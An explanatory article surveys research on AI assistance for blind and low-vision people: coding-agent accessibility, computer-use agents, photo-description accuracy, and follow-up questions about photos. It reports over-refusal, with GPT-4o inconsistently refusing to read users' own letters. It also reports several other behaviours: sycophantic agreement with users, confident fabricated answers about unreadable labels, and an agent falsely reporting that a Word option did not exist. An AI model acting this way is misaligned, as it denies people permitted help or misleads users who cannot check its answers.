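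Complaints have continued, though. For *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque (2026) collected public bug reports and forum posts about five coding tools up to 15 June 2026. Haque used three language models to classify them and kept the 600 that all three labelled as about visual accessibility. A manual check of 50 of these agreed with the models on 47. Claude Code accounted for 263 of the 600, Copilot for 122, Cursor for 87, OpenAI's Codex for 71 and the open-source OpenCode for 57. The reports cover poor colour contrast and text that is hard to enlarge, as well as screen reader faults.

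The tools can't be ranked by these counts, partly because Claude Code had more reports to search, with 1,430 of the 2,652 that matched Haque's keywords. Blind people may also file few complaints about a tool they can't use at all, because they give up on it. One participant in Cha and colleagues' study had "zero interest in going back" to a tool after a bad start, even though he thought its makers might have fixed it.

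Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window where users type commands and read text. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it now has a screen reader mode that turns menus into numbered lists, reads changes to the code line by line and rings a bell when the program needs the user's attention. These are the right features, but the mode is off by default, even when a screen reader is running, so a blind programmer who hasn't heard of it starts with the version made for sighted people.

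### Programs that blind people build for themselves

Besides making camera tools, blind people can use coding agents to repair some inaccessible software themselves. Programming this way is called "vibe coding". In AccessWorld's *DIY Accessibility* (2026), a writer with "essentially no coding knowledge" describes trying it after a session at the American Council of the Blind's convention. The writer sees blind and low-vision people use Claude and Codex most for this.

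The needs are often small and specific. One of Cha and colleagues' participants had trouble moving between the chat and the main call in Skype, so he had ChatGPT write a fix in JavaScript, a language he said he was bad at. OpenAI's *Making websites easier to read with ChatGPT* (2026) profiles James Warnken, an accessibility specialist whose eye disease has damaged his central vision. He used ChatGPT to make browser buttons that turn hard-to-read text black or white in one click. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but the buttons are simple enough that there is little reason to doubt they work.

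Fixes like these suit blind builders, who can test them directly. If a script should add headings to a page, a blind person can press the heading key and find out at once whether it worked. Camera tools are harder to test. When a tool for finding an Uber stays silent, its user can't easily tell whether the code has failed or the car hasn't arrived. Participants in the study by Seehorn and colleagues put their camera tools through a total of 68 rounds of work.

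These fixes can also break when a company redesigns its page, and whoever made them has to repair them. Some of Cha and colleagues' participants worried that developers would use AI as an excuse to stop labeling buttons. One disagreed, saying AI already knew more about accessibility than the average developer. Both could be right if AI writes better code by default but companies spend less on testing it with blind people.

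### Letting an agent operate the computer

Another way to get around an inaccessible program is to have AI operate it. A computer-use agent clicks and types in other programs on a user's instruction. In principle, a blind person could say "make the margins two inches" instead of searching Word's menus. Most of these agents are designed for people who can watch the pointer move, so Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built one called OLLA for screen reader users, described in *Are We There Yet?*

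A keyboard shortcut opens OLLA from anywhere in Windows, and the user types a command. OLLA sends the model a screenshot and the interface tree, which lists the names, types and positions of the controls on the screen, the same kind of information that screen readers rely on. The model chooses one action, OLLA carries it out and gives audio feedback, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

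Eight blind people aged 24 to 68, including two who called themselves beginners, used OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel, Outlook, Zoom and Spotify. OLLA used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The researchers later ran the same commands through four other models, and four people judged every attempt. They counted an attempt as partial if the agent completed at least one necessary step but not the whole task.

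| Model | Success | Partial | Failure | Steps completed in partial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude is small enough to be chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven because GPT-5 worked on participants' own computers while they were using them, whereas the other models started each task in a freshly opened program. GPT-5 did best in Calculator (65%) and worst in OneNote (35%). Kodandaram and colleagues have published the commands so that others can rerun them. Companies have released much stronger models since the study, so the success rate is probably higher now, but it is still worth understanding how the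 agents failed.

**Finding the control.** In about a quarter of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, it tried to use a control that wasn't there or wasn't where it expected. Asked to protect a document with a password, it looked under Word's Home tab instead of Review. In about a fifth, the control was hidden behind another menu. For a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the edge of the small grid that Word shows first, when they needed to open a separate dialog. (An attempt could fail in more than one way, so these shares overlap.)

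In one case the agent couldn't find Word's custom margins and reported that the option didn't exist. A sighted user could see the mistake by glancing at the menu. A blind user could check by searching the menu with a screen reader, but the reason for using the agent was to avoid that search. A user who didn't check might wrongly believe that Word can't set custom margins.

Agents also had trouble with commands that took several steps, and they lost track of where they were. When told to create a new Excel sheet and switch back to the previous one, the agent created the sheet but could not identify which one had been open before. A user who didn't notice could start typing into the wrong sheet, since cell names such as B2 are the same on both. When asked to copy a chart from Excel into Word, agents often did only half the task, and the user would have to search the Word document to discover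 that the chart wasn't there.

GPT-5 dropped part of the instruction in about a fifth of its 431 partial attempts. When told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, it sometimes changed only the font. When told to centre a page number, it put the number on the right. These failures are probably the hardest to notice by ear, though a sighted teacher or employer would see them at once. A screen reader normally reads words in the same voice whatever their size, so the user has to ask for the formatting separately.

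Excel formulas carry a similar risk. When asked for the average of cells B2 to B10, agents sometimes wrote an incomplete or incorrect formula. If the formula still produces a number, the screen reader will read that number the same way it would read a correct one.

**Knowing when to stop.** In 18% of its partial attempts, GPT-5 stopped too early, continued needlessly or repeated itself. In one case it created the requested sheet, didn't detect that the task was done, and kept adding more sheets. OLLA gives feedback after every action, so a listener could mistake this for progress. In another case the agent chose PDF as the file format but never pressed the final Save button. The user might not find out until they tried to attach the file to an email.

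The 52.5% rate is hard to apply to everyday life. The researchers encouraged people to give at least ten commands a day, so some commands may have been for easy tasks they wouldn't otherwise have handed over. Participants also avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had failed before, which would also raise the rate. Kodandaram and colleagues didn't test websites, where people do much of their banking and shopping.

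Participants mostly suggested ways the agent could help without fully automating a task. One wanted it to say "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next" when he got stuck. A 68-year-old wanted it to ask before clicking anything important. A 59-year-old, one of the two beginners, wanted it to explain how a program is organised so that he could do the task himself next time.

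## Taking the photo: how image quality affects descriptions

A screen reader can identify a button by its name in the program's code, but a jar in a cupboard has no such name, so a blind person photographs it for an AI model to describe. The model has only the photo to work from. If the photo is blurred or shows only half the label, the model has less information, and the photographer may not know that anything is wrong.

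### Why the photos go wrong

Sighted photographers can use the screen to adjust the picture before taking it, but blind photographers judge by touch where the phone and the object are, often with one in each hand. The lens is usually near a corner of the phone, so someone who centres the phone over a label may point the camera to one side of it.

Bad framing leaves information out of the photo completely. If half a brand name falls outside the picture, none of the image patches the model processes contain the missing half. Blur, which comes from a moving hand or from holding the object too close to focus, smears each point into its neighbours. A large logo usually stays legible, but small print, which often gives the flavour or dose, doesn't.

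A rotated photo still shows all the letters, but models learn mostly from upright pictures and read sideways or upside-down text less well. A blind person may have no way to tell which end of a tin is the top. Glare turns part of a shiny package white and hides the letters underneath. On a tin or bottle, less than half of the label faces the camera, and the letters near the edges look squashed.

Image quality problems are common. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 265 photos that blind people took of medicine packaging. Only 46% of the photos were legible.

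### What users say about taking photos

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the US who regularly used AI to describe images. Most were well educated, and about three quarters used AI to identify products at least once a week. Even so, only 23% usually got what they wanted from a single photo, and most needed two or three. Nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information, and another fifth said it took five to nine.

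Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. They thought framing, blur and distance harmed descriptions most. Fifteen people weren't sure whether rotation mattered.

Existing apps gave blind users limited help with taking photos. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps as a barcode or object comes into view. Fourteen people praised this feature, but 27 had mixed or bad experiences, and one person called it "a game of hot and cold". Be My AI can comment on a poor photo and suggest taking another, and 26 of the 47 people who discussed this found it useful. The others often complained that it didn't explain how to fix the problem. One said that many users have been blind from birth and "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough.

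Participants' most frequent complaint was that accurate descriptions left out the important detail. For example, an app would read everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour. Some errors were dangerous, as when an app described tinned pears as peaches to someone whose husband is very allergic to peaches. Still, more than 45% of participants said they relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels.

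### Testing four models on blind people's photos

To measure how much the flaws matter, Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 photos from the VizWiz collection, all taken by blind people. They kept photos that contained text and that most crowdworkers had been able to describe. From these they picked a clean group, in which at least four of five crowdworkers had seen no flaw, and a flawed group, in which at least four had reported the same flaw. They then kept only photos of a single packaged product that they could identify themselves, which left 729 clean photos and 1,130 flawed ones. Four researchers spent more than three months recording each product's type, brand and variety.

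The team gave all 1,859 photos to four models. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 came from the same generation of OpenAI models that ran Be My AI and Seeing AI at the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash is Google's. People can download Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B and run them on their own computers, without sending their photos to a company.

Four researchers judged the 7,436 captions without knowing which model wrote each one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety and contained no serious error. They forgave spelling mistakes and accepted "soft drink" for "soda", but rejected "12-pack" for a 12-ounce can. On a trial set of 200 captions they agreed closely, scoring 0.859 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

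| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57% | 67% | 36% | 19% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77% | 71% | 47% | 28% |
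| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| Any two or more flaws | 670 | 69% | 67% | 36% | 28% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

(The last two rows also include photos with rarer flaws, such as bad lighting.)

GPT-4.1 misidentified the product in 295 photos, 284 of which were flawed. Its errors therefore came mostly from difficulty recognising products in bad pictures, not from unfamiliarity with them. The researchers had kept only photos in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online, so the flawed photos still showed enough for a patient person to identify it.

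Models can complete a product name from fragments when the package is distinctive, but they fail when several products look alike. GPT and Gemini correctly identified Tide Pods in a photo that cut off the first three letters of "Tide" and the last two of "Pods". When a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero didn't show the brand, GPT answered Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models answered Pepsi Zero. Gemini misidentified a blurred tin of kidney beans as sliced strawberries and also described a picture of strawberries on the label.

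Small movements of the camera could change whether a model recognized a product. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a chest medicine, when it was blurred and sideways and the frame cut the "M" in half. Three of the four got it right in another photo, where the box was still blurred and sideways but the whole "M" was showing.

The 75% figure reflects a strict standard. "A can of beans" with no brand failed just as "strawberries" did, so the remaining 25% includes both incomplete and false captions. Garg and colleagues also told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. The models therefore had to describe bad photos without warning the user, and the test can't show how often they would otherwise have done so. An app that allows such warnings might do less harm than these figures suggest.

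The test may also overstate how well the models perform, because Garg and colleagues took their photos from the part of VizWiz that developers use for training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, avoided that part because models might already have seen the photos. The photos also date from 2020 or earlier, and newer phones are better at preventing blur, though the user still has to aim the camera at a label. All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones, although the annotated photos are available.

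### What each flaw and label did to accuracy

Photos often have more than one flaw, so Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each flaw changes the odds of a correct caption when the others are held constant. Across the four models, blur reduced the odds by 88%, bad framing by 85% and rotation by 80%.

These are reductions in odds, which can sound more drastic than the change in accuracy. Odds of 4 to 1 mean four correct captions for every wrong one, or 80% accuracy. The estimates for GPT-4.1 on upright photos give:

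odds = e^(4.11 − 2.78 × blur − 2.50 × framing + 2.04 × blur × framing)

Here "blur" and "framing" are 1 if the photo has that flaw and 0 if it doesn't. A clean photo has odds of about 61 to 1, or 98% accuracy. A blurred one has odds of just under 4 to 1, or 79% accuracy. Its odds are 94% lower than the clean photo's, but its accuracy is about 19 percentage points lower.

The formula's last term makes the combined damage from two flaws smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For a photo that is both blurred and badly framed, the formula predicts 70% accuracy, close to the 71% that GPT scored. Without the last term, it would predict 24%. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photo is bad enough, further damage makes less difference. One likely reason is that the flaws remove some of the same information. For example, cutting off small print does no further harm if blur has already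 made it unreadable.

Blur hurt GPT and Llama most, rotation hurt Molmo most, and bad framing hurt Gemini slightly more than blur did. If an app switches models, someone who has learned to hold the phone still might need to worry more about which way up the object is.

In clean photos, curved labels made little difference to how well GPT identified products. It identified 99% of products with rounded labels and 98% of products with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Yet people in the survey complained that apps wouldn't read "all instructions on rounded bottles like eye drop bottles". The two findings are compatible because the test asked only what the product was. The brand and variety are usually on the front, while instructions and ingredients wrap around the side. The researchers also left ingredient lists and expiry dates out of the test because they couldn't record them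 reliably. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT can read a dose on a curved label.

Large panels of text, such as nutrition labels, cut the odds of a correct caption by 44% across the models. The drop was clearest for Molmo, whose accuracy on clean photos fell from 87% to 73%. It once read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. In badly framed photos, a text panel instead raised the odds by about a third. A paragraph about a frozen meal, for example, can still identify it when the name is out of the frame.

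### How far a test on clean photos misleads

Someone who tested GPT-4.1 only on clean photos would report 98% accuracy. If a share q of a user's photos is flawed, the accuracy that user gets is:

A = 0.98(1 − q) + 0.75q = 0.98 − 0.23q

Accuracy therefore falls by about 2.3 percentage points for every ten additional flawed photos in a hundred. In the test set, 1,130 of the 1,859 photos (61%) are flawed, which gives an accuracy of 84%. The error rate is then 16%, eight times the 2% rate with no flawed photos.

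The researchers chose the flawed and clean photos separately and left out those that crowdworkers disagreed about, so 61% isn't the natural rate of flawed photos. Before they narrowed the groups to products, they had 5,432 flawed photos and 2,599 clean ones, which makes q 68% and accuracy 82%. Those two groups make up only about a third of the original 23,431 photos. For a practised user with a new phone, q could be far lower. If 25% of the photos were flawed, accuracy would be 92%.

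The formula also leaves out photos so poor that nobody could identify the product. If a tenth of a user's photos were like that and the model always failed on them, the 84% figure would drop to about 76%. Users may notice those failures more easily if the model gives a vague answer, but the strawberry example shows that it may not.

Most people take more than one photo. A second photo helps most when the user knows that the first one failed.

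### Asking for another photo

An app could check the photo and ask for a better one before answering. If 61% of photos are flawed, the app catches half of these, and every replacement is clean, about 30% of the final photos would be flawed and accuracy would rise from 84% to 91%. Real replacements wouldn't all be clean, and retaking photos takes the user time, but the potential gain is large.

It is hard to get a model to recognise when a photo shows too little. Instructing it to decline isn't reliable. Garg and colleagues cite work on similarly poor photos in which the best such instruction reached only 78% accuracy. They recommend partial abstention, where the model gives the parts it is confident of and leaves out the rest. One test photo showed a packet of McCormick seasoning with the end of the name "Great Guacamole" missing. GPT and Gemini both got the brand right, but GPT called the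 product "Great Sample" and Gemini called it "Great American Potato". A more useful answer would have been "McCormick seasoning mix, but the right side of the name is out of view", which also tells the user which way to move.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could give that kind of direction. They took about 1,400 VizWiz photos that didn't contain the answer to the question asked about them, and had 26 people judge whether moving the camera would help and, if so, which way. The annotators agreed on a useful direction for only 291 photos, about a fifth. For another 230, they agreed that moving the camera wouldn't help, and they disagreed about most of the rest. So even sighted people often can't tell from one photo where the missing information is.

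The team added 300 photos that needed no change and gave models six options: leave the camera alone, move it left, right, up or down, or accept that moving it wouldn't help. They also used software to make training examples. It takes a photo that a model already answers correctly and crops away part of the object. If the model then fails, the right direction is the one that would bring the missing part back. After training on these examples, the best open model beat GPT-4o by three percentage points. The task covers only framing, so it has no option for "hold still", "turn the tin round" or "move away from the lamp".

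Software could also try to repair a bad photo. Garg and colleagues suggest generating several plausible versions of the missing part and describing each one. This can't recover a brand name that the camera never captured, but if the versions disagreed, with one showing Sprite and another Pepsi, the app could ask for a new photo.

### Spoken guidance and live video

Guidance given while the user is still aiming avoids some of this trial and error, and several people in the survey asked for it. Google's Pixel phones already had a version for ordinary photography called Guided Frame, which tells people to tilt their face or pan the camera and then takes the picture automatically (Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates*). In 2025 Google added Gemini to improve the audio hints (Google's *5 new things Gemini can do on Pixel*). According to Google's help page, the subjects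 it recognises for framing include faces, pets, food and documents, and it works best with one subject. These cues suit portraits better than labels, because a jar can be centred in the frame while its ingredients list faces away from the camera.

With live video, the user can ask a question, move the object and ask again without taking a new photo. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) had eight blind and low-vision people try the video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. Four of the tasks involved objects and five involved finding their way around, indoors and outdoors, with two researchers beside them for safety.

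Video worked well for still objects. One participant held up three chocolate bars and got the right answer about which had the most cocoa. Another wanted ChatGPT to read a label, and it asked him to angle the label to reduce the glare. When he said he wasn't sure how, it told him to tilt the label a little away from the light. He tried, and it then read the label. People in the survey found this kind of instruction missing from Be My AI, which told them there was a problem but not how to fix it.

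When he asked whether the new angle was better, ChatGPT said it was. That seems to have been true, but Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often agreed too readily and sometimes confirmed things that were wrong. This could undo much of the benefit of its guidance, because a user adjusting a camera by ear depends on accurate answers to "Is this better?" ChatGPT also didn't describe changes as they happened, so participants had to keep repeating their questions while moving.

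Blind users reported the same limitation in Google's video mode, Gemini Live. In *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* (2025), a discussion on AppleVis, a user called SeasonKing preferred it to Be My AI because reframing was so quick. But the discussion also includes a complaint that Gemini didn't alert users when the object they were looking for came into view. Someone sweeping a phone across a shelf would have to keep asking whether the object was in view.

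Google has since tried to address the framing problem with Guided vision, a Gemini Live mode that Kay announced in September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that it reached Android phones on 1 October. The user shares their camera, asks a question and hears descriptions during the conversation. If Gemini needs a better view, it can tell the user to pan right, tilt down or step back. Kay's examples include reading the fine print on a food label and a menu in a dim restaurant, and Keverenge adds finding a dropped earbud and matching the colours of clothes. The mode runs on Android 9 and later, so it works on older phones, and users can open it from the TalkBack menu.

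Google's footnote warns that Guided vision can make mistakes and isn't a medical device, a mobility aid or a substitute for safe-travel guides. The ban on using it for navigation and obstacle detection is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about distance and position. The ban may be hard to follow in practice, because although "Pan across the room" is only a camera instruction, someone who hears that there is a chair on the left will probably act on it.

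More than 1,000 members of a testing network run by Aira, the remote interpreting service, helped develop Guided vision, according to Keverenge. Google and Aira had earlier tested a related prototype from Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* that could describe a scene as the camera moved. Those testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and an Aira interpreter stayed silently on the line (Braille Monitor, 2025). Little of this testing is public. No user study of Guided vision appears to have been published by early December 2026, and neither Kay's announcement nor Keverenge's report gives a figure for how often its directions lead to a readable picture. The closest evidence is the ChatGPT study, which had eight participants and tested a different company's model.

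Some blind people may also struggle to follow guidance of any kind. People in Garg and colleagues' survey described disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone steady or angle it, and some had to control their breathing to avoid blur. For them, more instructions could mean more work. Garg and colleagues therefore argue that developers should make models better at reading bad photos, by training them on pictures like the ones blind people take, before expecting users to take better ones.

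## Asking follow-up questions about a photo

Even with a clear photo, an app that gives a single description has to pick out a few details without knowing why the user took the picture. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues studied such an app in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024). One participant photographed a chapel because she wanted to go in only if nobody else was there. The description didn't mention any people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. She was right, but the software could have missed someone in a dark pew.

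If an app takes questions, she can ask whether anyone is there. People can also ask about things that no general description would include. In a later study by the same team, a man who had left old furniture out for donation wanted to know whether it was gone, so he photographed the spot and asked whether there was a patch of dirt next to the sidewalk. VizWiz users could ask questions too, but only one per picture, and they had to ask it before hearing anything about the photo.

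### Two weeks with a GPT-4o app

The later study, which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues published in 2026, gives the most detailed record so far of blind people questioning an AI about their own photos. The team recruited 20 people through the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, a San Francisco nonprofit. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision, and they were 19 to 75 years old. Each used an iPhone app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers built the app to work like Seeing AI because commercial apps don't let outsiders collect usage data.

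VisionPal ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When someone took a photo, the app sent it to the model with instructions to describe it in one sentence, skip anything obvious to a blind person and give information likely to be useful. The user could then ask questions in a chat, and the app resent the photo and the whole conversation with each question. Afterward, the user filled out a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. The researchers encouraged people to use the app daily but told them not to base critical decisions on it alone.

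Participants asked at least one question in 375 of their 551 entries (68%), and they asked 626 in all. These conversations averaged 1.7 questions, and the longest had seven. A potter started 46 of them, many about how his clay sculptures would look to sighted people. Another man, who was moving house, photographed his boxes and asked which one had come from a particular shop.

The 68% is probably higher than it would be with an ordinary app, because the researchers kept descriptions to one sentence to encourage questions. One participant, a paralympic athlete, said getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth", and she preferred apps that told her more without being asked. Others didn't want to dictate questions in public.

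### Accurate descriptions, unreliable answers

The researchers gave each opening description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. The average score was 2.9, and 505 descriptions (91.8%) had no hallucinations.

Before assessing the answers, they set aside 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, for example because it was too blurred or didn't show what the person was asking about. That left 549 questions. In the table, "true" includes incomplete answers that contained nothing false.

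| Result | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) | Everything else (393) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, complete or incomplete | 63.0% | 41.0% | 71.8% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% | 7.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 4.0% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Only 56.6% of the questions got an answer that was both correct and complete. The 22.2% error rate slightly understates how often answers were wrong, because it includes questions that got no answer. Of the 468 answers people received, 26% contained something false. For text and graphics, the figure was 46% (54 of 118).

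The average score of 2.9 is hard to compare with these percentages because it's on a different scale. When both are counted the same way, 26% of answers contained something false, about three times the rate for descriptions (about 8%).

Questions about text and graphics made up 28% of all questions but 44% of the false answers. Many errors involved numbers. Besides the wrong doses and addresses, GPT-4o gave people wrong cooking temperatures and portion sizes, and sometimes left out the cooking time. It did best on visible qualities such as colour and condition, where 77% of answers were fully correct. Nearly a third of its answers about location were at least partly false, though people asked only 21 such questions.

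These rates leave out the 77 unanswerable questions, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o made up answers to them. The share of all 626 questions that got a false answer could be anywhere from about 19%, if it never did, to about 32%, if it always did. The researchers observed that GPT-4o gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable instead of declining, which suggests the true figure is above 19%.

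Results also differed a lot between people. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) had analysed 60 of the entries, from six participants, and judged 72.5% of the answers correct. One participant got correct answers to all six of her questions, while another got wrong answers to four of 11. The full analysis is the better guide, but 20 people are too few to show how often a typical user would get correct answers.

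### One wrong answer, step by step

A 53-year-old man with low vision photographed some cheese to find out whether it was still fresh. VisionPal sent the photo to GPT-4o with its standing instruction and returned a one-sentence description. A description like "a piece of cheese on a plate" would be true of fresh or spoiled cheese, so he needed to ask a follow-up question about freshness.

He asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" The app sent the model the photo, the description and his question. GPT-4o replied that there was no visible blue mold. A friend nearby looked at the cheese and saw mold on it.

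The mold may have taken up very little of the picture, but the question required a yes or a no, and "No" sounds the same whether it is a narrow guess or nearly certain. The word "visible" is a slight hedge, but few listeners would take it as a warning. He gave the answer a low trust rating because his friend was there to correct it, and if he had been alone, he might have rated it highly and eaten the cheese.

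### Why questions fail more often

A model describing a photo can leave out details that are hard to see. If the brand on a jar is clear but the small print isn't, "a jar of tomato sauce" is still an accurate description, and the researchers' scoring did not penalize omissions. But someone who then asks how long to heat the sauce needs information from the small print, even if the photo shows it badly.

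As an invented example, suppose a label has eight clear details, which a model reads correctly 98% of the time, and two unclear ones, which it reads correctly only 60% of the time. A description that mentions three of the clear details will contain no errors about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94), but the answer to a question about an unclear detail will be correct only 60% of the time. The same model, given the same photo, therefore appears excellent when tested on the description and poor when tested on the question. People's questions also lean toward the harder details, because they have little reason to ask about what the description already covers.

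Numbers are especially risky because a model can't do much to correct a misread number from the surrounding text. It can complete a half-hidden brand name from the rest of the package, but "heat for 6 minutes" and "heat for 8 minutes" are equally plausible.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training is also a cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer a confident answer to "I'm not sure". The diary study can't test this, though GPT-4o did answer from unreadable text, which fits the explanation. The researchers also point to evidence that models become less reliable as conversations get longer, but that can't explain much here because most people asked only one or two questions.

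No one appears to have repeated the diary study with a newer model. Newer models probably read small print better, and they seem more likely to report when they can't see something. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested models by giving them a blank image with a question. Early versions concluded that nearly all the models' responses were attempts to please the user. The corrected version found that many models had stated that the image was black, and that more accurate models made up fewer answers. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, invented an answer only 1.1% of the time. However, a blank image is the easiest case, because a nearly legible label gives a model much more to guess from.

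Instructions can help too. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models on 900 questions that a picture couldn't answer. One change to the instructions raised the share of questions that models declined by 30 percentage points in one version and 45 in another, while a different change made no clear difference. VisionPal gave GPT-4o no instructions about uncertainty, so the model may do better with them than it did in the diary study. But an app that declines more often could also decline more questions about readable text. Telling users how sure the model is, one of nine behaviours that the diary researchers recommend, would avoid some of these unnecessary refusals.

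### High ratings for wrong answers

Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76, where 4 meant "trustworthy". They gave a trust rating below 3 in only 26 of the 446 completed surveys.

An average of 3.76 falls short of complete trust, and it may be about right for an app that usually describes photos correctly. One woman said she "never fully trusted the app", partly because human descriptions had nearly always been more accurate in her experience. But people could lower their rating for a particular answer only if they found out it was wrong, and low ratings typically came from people who had. One man gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread his seat number on a plane and caused confusion during boarding. A woman marked down an answer that sent her to the wrong place for a button on a car stereo.

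People are unlikely to notice a wrong dose or portion size as quickly. The researchers don't report ratings separately for entries with false answers, so it is unclear from the study how many of those errors went unnoticed. Comparing ratings for false and accurate answers would be more useful than the overall averages.

Satisfaction also reflects more than accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that the answers were right. One man asked about the order of the buttons above his plane seat and got an inaccurate answer. He was still enthusiastic and said this kind of access could be "really life-changing", because the answer helped him begin to make sense of a panel he had no other way to read. That help is reasonable to value, even though the answer was wrong.

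### What improved since the earlier study

The chapel photo comes from the team's first diary study, which ran before apps like Be My AI were available. For two weeks, sixteen blind and low-vision people used an app built on a Microsoft captioning model. The app could describe a scene but not read text. Of the 316 descriptions Gonzalez and colleagues analysed, 101 (31.96%) got the top accuracy score and 114 got the lowest, meaning the description didn't match at all what a sighted person would see. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5 and trust 2.43 out of 4.

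One woman asked what was on a church pew and heard "a wood cabinet with a white device and a white device on it". She worked out that the white devices were sheets of paper with sermon notes, and rated the description fairly high. GPT-4o's descriptions seldom needed decoding like this, and only four got the lowest score.

But the two scores measure different things. In the first study, a top score meant that the description mostly matched a sighted person's view of the photo, so leaving out something important could lower the score. In the second study, only false statements could lower it. One man complained that the first app had missed the dishes and silverware in his sink. Under the second study's rules, a caption that said only "a kitchen sink" would have received full marks. The change in scoring must account for some of the rise from 32% to 92%, though probably not most of it, because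 so many of the old descriptions were wrong.

The trust ratings are also hard to compare. The researchers convert 3.76 out of 5 to 3.07 out of 4, but the first scale ran from "not at all" to "to a great extent" and the second from "not at all trustworthy" to "extremely trustworthy", and people may not use the two in the same way. The ratings also came from different people, and the second group gave the newer model harder tasks because they could ask for exact text, which the first app didn't offer.

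### Refusals over names and addresses

GPT-4o declined to answer 59 questions that the researchers thought could be answered from the photo. Of these, 28 were about text and 15 were about identifying people or objects. The model seems to have refused most of the text questions because it treated the content as sensitive. This is a common problem for blind users, since letters, bills and prescriptions are among the things they most need read. Sensitive content appeared in 91 of the 551 entries.

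The refusals followed no pattern users could learn. GPT-4o read one man a whole letter, including details of his salary payments, but refused to read similar details from another man's mail. A 19-year-old woman got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two other participants had no trouble getting descriptions of their own appearance. Another man got around a refusal by accident when his request came out as "Discord a man there".

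VisionPal placed no restrictions on what the model could discuss, so the refusals came from OpenAI's model or the filters around it. The researchers think the content, the wording and the composition of the photo all played a part. A model learns when to refuse from training examples, so a small change in any of these factors can affect whether it refuses.

There is a reasonable case for refusing to name a stranger from a photo of their face, because the answer gives the photographer information they didn't have. The case is much weaker for a letter. A sighted person holding the letter can already read it, so a refusal keeps the contents only from someone who can't. The blind person then has to show the letter to a relative or a volunteer, which is less private. (Developers may also be thinking of software that extracts personal details from thousands of photos, where a refusal does protect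 people.)

Some safety tests reward refusals without making this distinction. *MLA-Trust* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that operate screens, treats a higher refusal rate on requests for personal information as better privacy protection. GPT-4o ranked first on one set of these requests by refusing 40% of them. A developer who aims for a high score on such a test could make the model less useful to a blind person trying to read their own mail.

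### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer in favour of one the user seems to prefer. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour in vision-language models, includes a photo of three soccer players. Two models counted three players when asked neutrally, but both answered two when the request hinted at that number.

A model may change its answer to match a hint in the question. A sighted user would notice this, but a blind user who asks "This is the decaf, isn't it?" may hear their own guess repeated and take it as confirmation. "What does the label say?" is a safer question because it doesn't suggest an answer.

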